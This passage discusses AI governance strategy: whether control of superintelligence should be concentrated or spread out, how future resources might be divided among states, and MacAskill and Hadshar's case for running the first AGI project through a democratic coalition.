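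Goodwill may not be enough for a near-best future, even if Herd is right about it. A kind ruler could give everyone a long and happy life but leave the rest of the universe empty, or fill it with something of little value. By MacAskill and Moorhouse's standard, that future could miss most of the value that was possible. Forethought adds that a lone ruler might hear only from flatterers. It expects that going from one powerholder to between 10 and 100 would bring most of the benefit of argument between equals.

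Herd has a stronger argument about the danger of many rulers. If everyone had an AI that could invent weapons and build better AI, defence would have to keep ahead of attack in every field at once. cousin_it replies that defences improve along with weapons, as medicine could against engineered germs. He considers the danger from overlords much more certain. Herd agrees that the world should choose neither extreme, and defends concentrated control only as the less dangerous of the two.

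His argument is about who can use superintelligence without restrictions, and these need not be the same people who own resources or choose goals. Another commenter in the debate suggests giving everyone access to an AI that refuses to help with weapons, with the restrictions chosen democratically and safeguards to stop anyone from seizing control. Nobody would then have an initiative right over the most dangerous acts, but millions of people could still pursue their own projects. Herd's single ruler, by contrast, could start anything without anyone being able to stop it.

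### Dividing the future among states

A settlement between governments would probably divide resources by state. Suppose the United States and China developed superintelligence together and agreed that each could do what it liked with its own part of space. Under the rights that moral trade assumes, neither could forbid what the other did in its part. A dictator could then rule enormous numbers of people in one of those parts who had never chosen to live there, and AI could make that rule permanent.

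Such a share would also add little to moral trade, because only the dictator's values would count, however many people lived in it. This is a reason to give shares to individuals or freely formed groups, and to let a government control its share only if it lets people leave. But an autocracy that can sabotage its rivals' AI projects has something like a veto over any settlement, and might refuse those terms. Refusal could lead to a race or a war, so a worse division may sometimes be the best available.

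In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), MacAskill and Rose Hadshar consider what happens if there is no settlement. They argue that the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, could become a world government in practice. If progress were fast enough, the project could soon disarm other countries, claim the resources of space and stop anyone else from catching up. They hold their conclusions weakly and consider only what this scenario would favour.

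They would want a coalition of democratic governments to run the project, so that the others could resist if one became authoritarian. A company would be worse, since its chief executive might ignore the board once the AI was powerful enough. They would give authoritarian states little formal power, but offer every outsider large benefits and credible promises to respect its sovereignty. Otherwise those states might steal the AI or bomb the data centres.

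They also argue that a coalition would capture most of the gain in moral diversity. Going from one ruler to a hundred million represented citizens multiplies the number of people with a say by a hundred million, while adding the rest of humanity multiplies it by only another 80. In a survey they cite, 64% of people across 24 countries thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join. Excluding most of humanity is still a serious injustice to the people left out, which this calculation omits.

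Votes in the coalition would have fixed weights. With one vote per country, about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times the voting power per person of the United States. With one vote per person, a country could take control by rapidly creating digital citizens. Fixed weights avoid both problems, but they could become very disproportionate as populations changed. MacAskill and Hadshar also want the first arrangement to be temporary, because people could design a better one with more thought and help from advanced AI.

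A vote in such a project would not alone give correct actors what the trade argument requires. If a hundred million citizens controlled the project by majority rule and one in a million was correct, the roughly 100 correct citizens could lose every vote. They could achieve much more if the permanent agreement gave them a share of resources that the majority could not take away.
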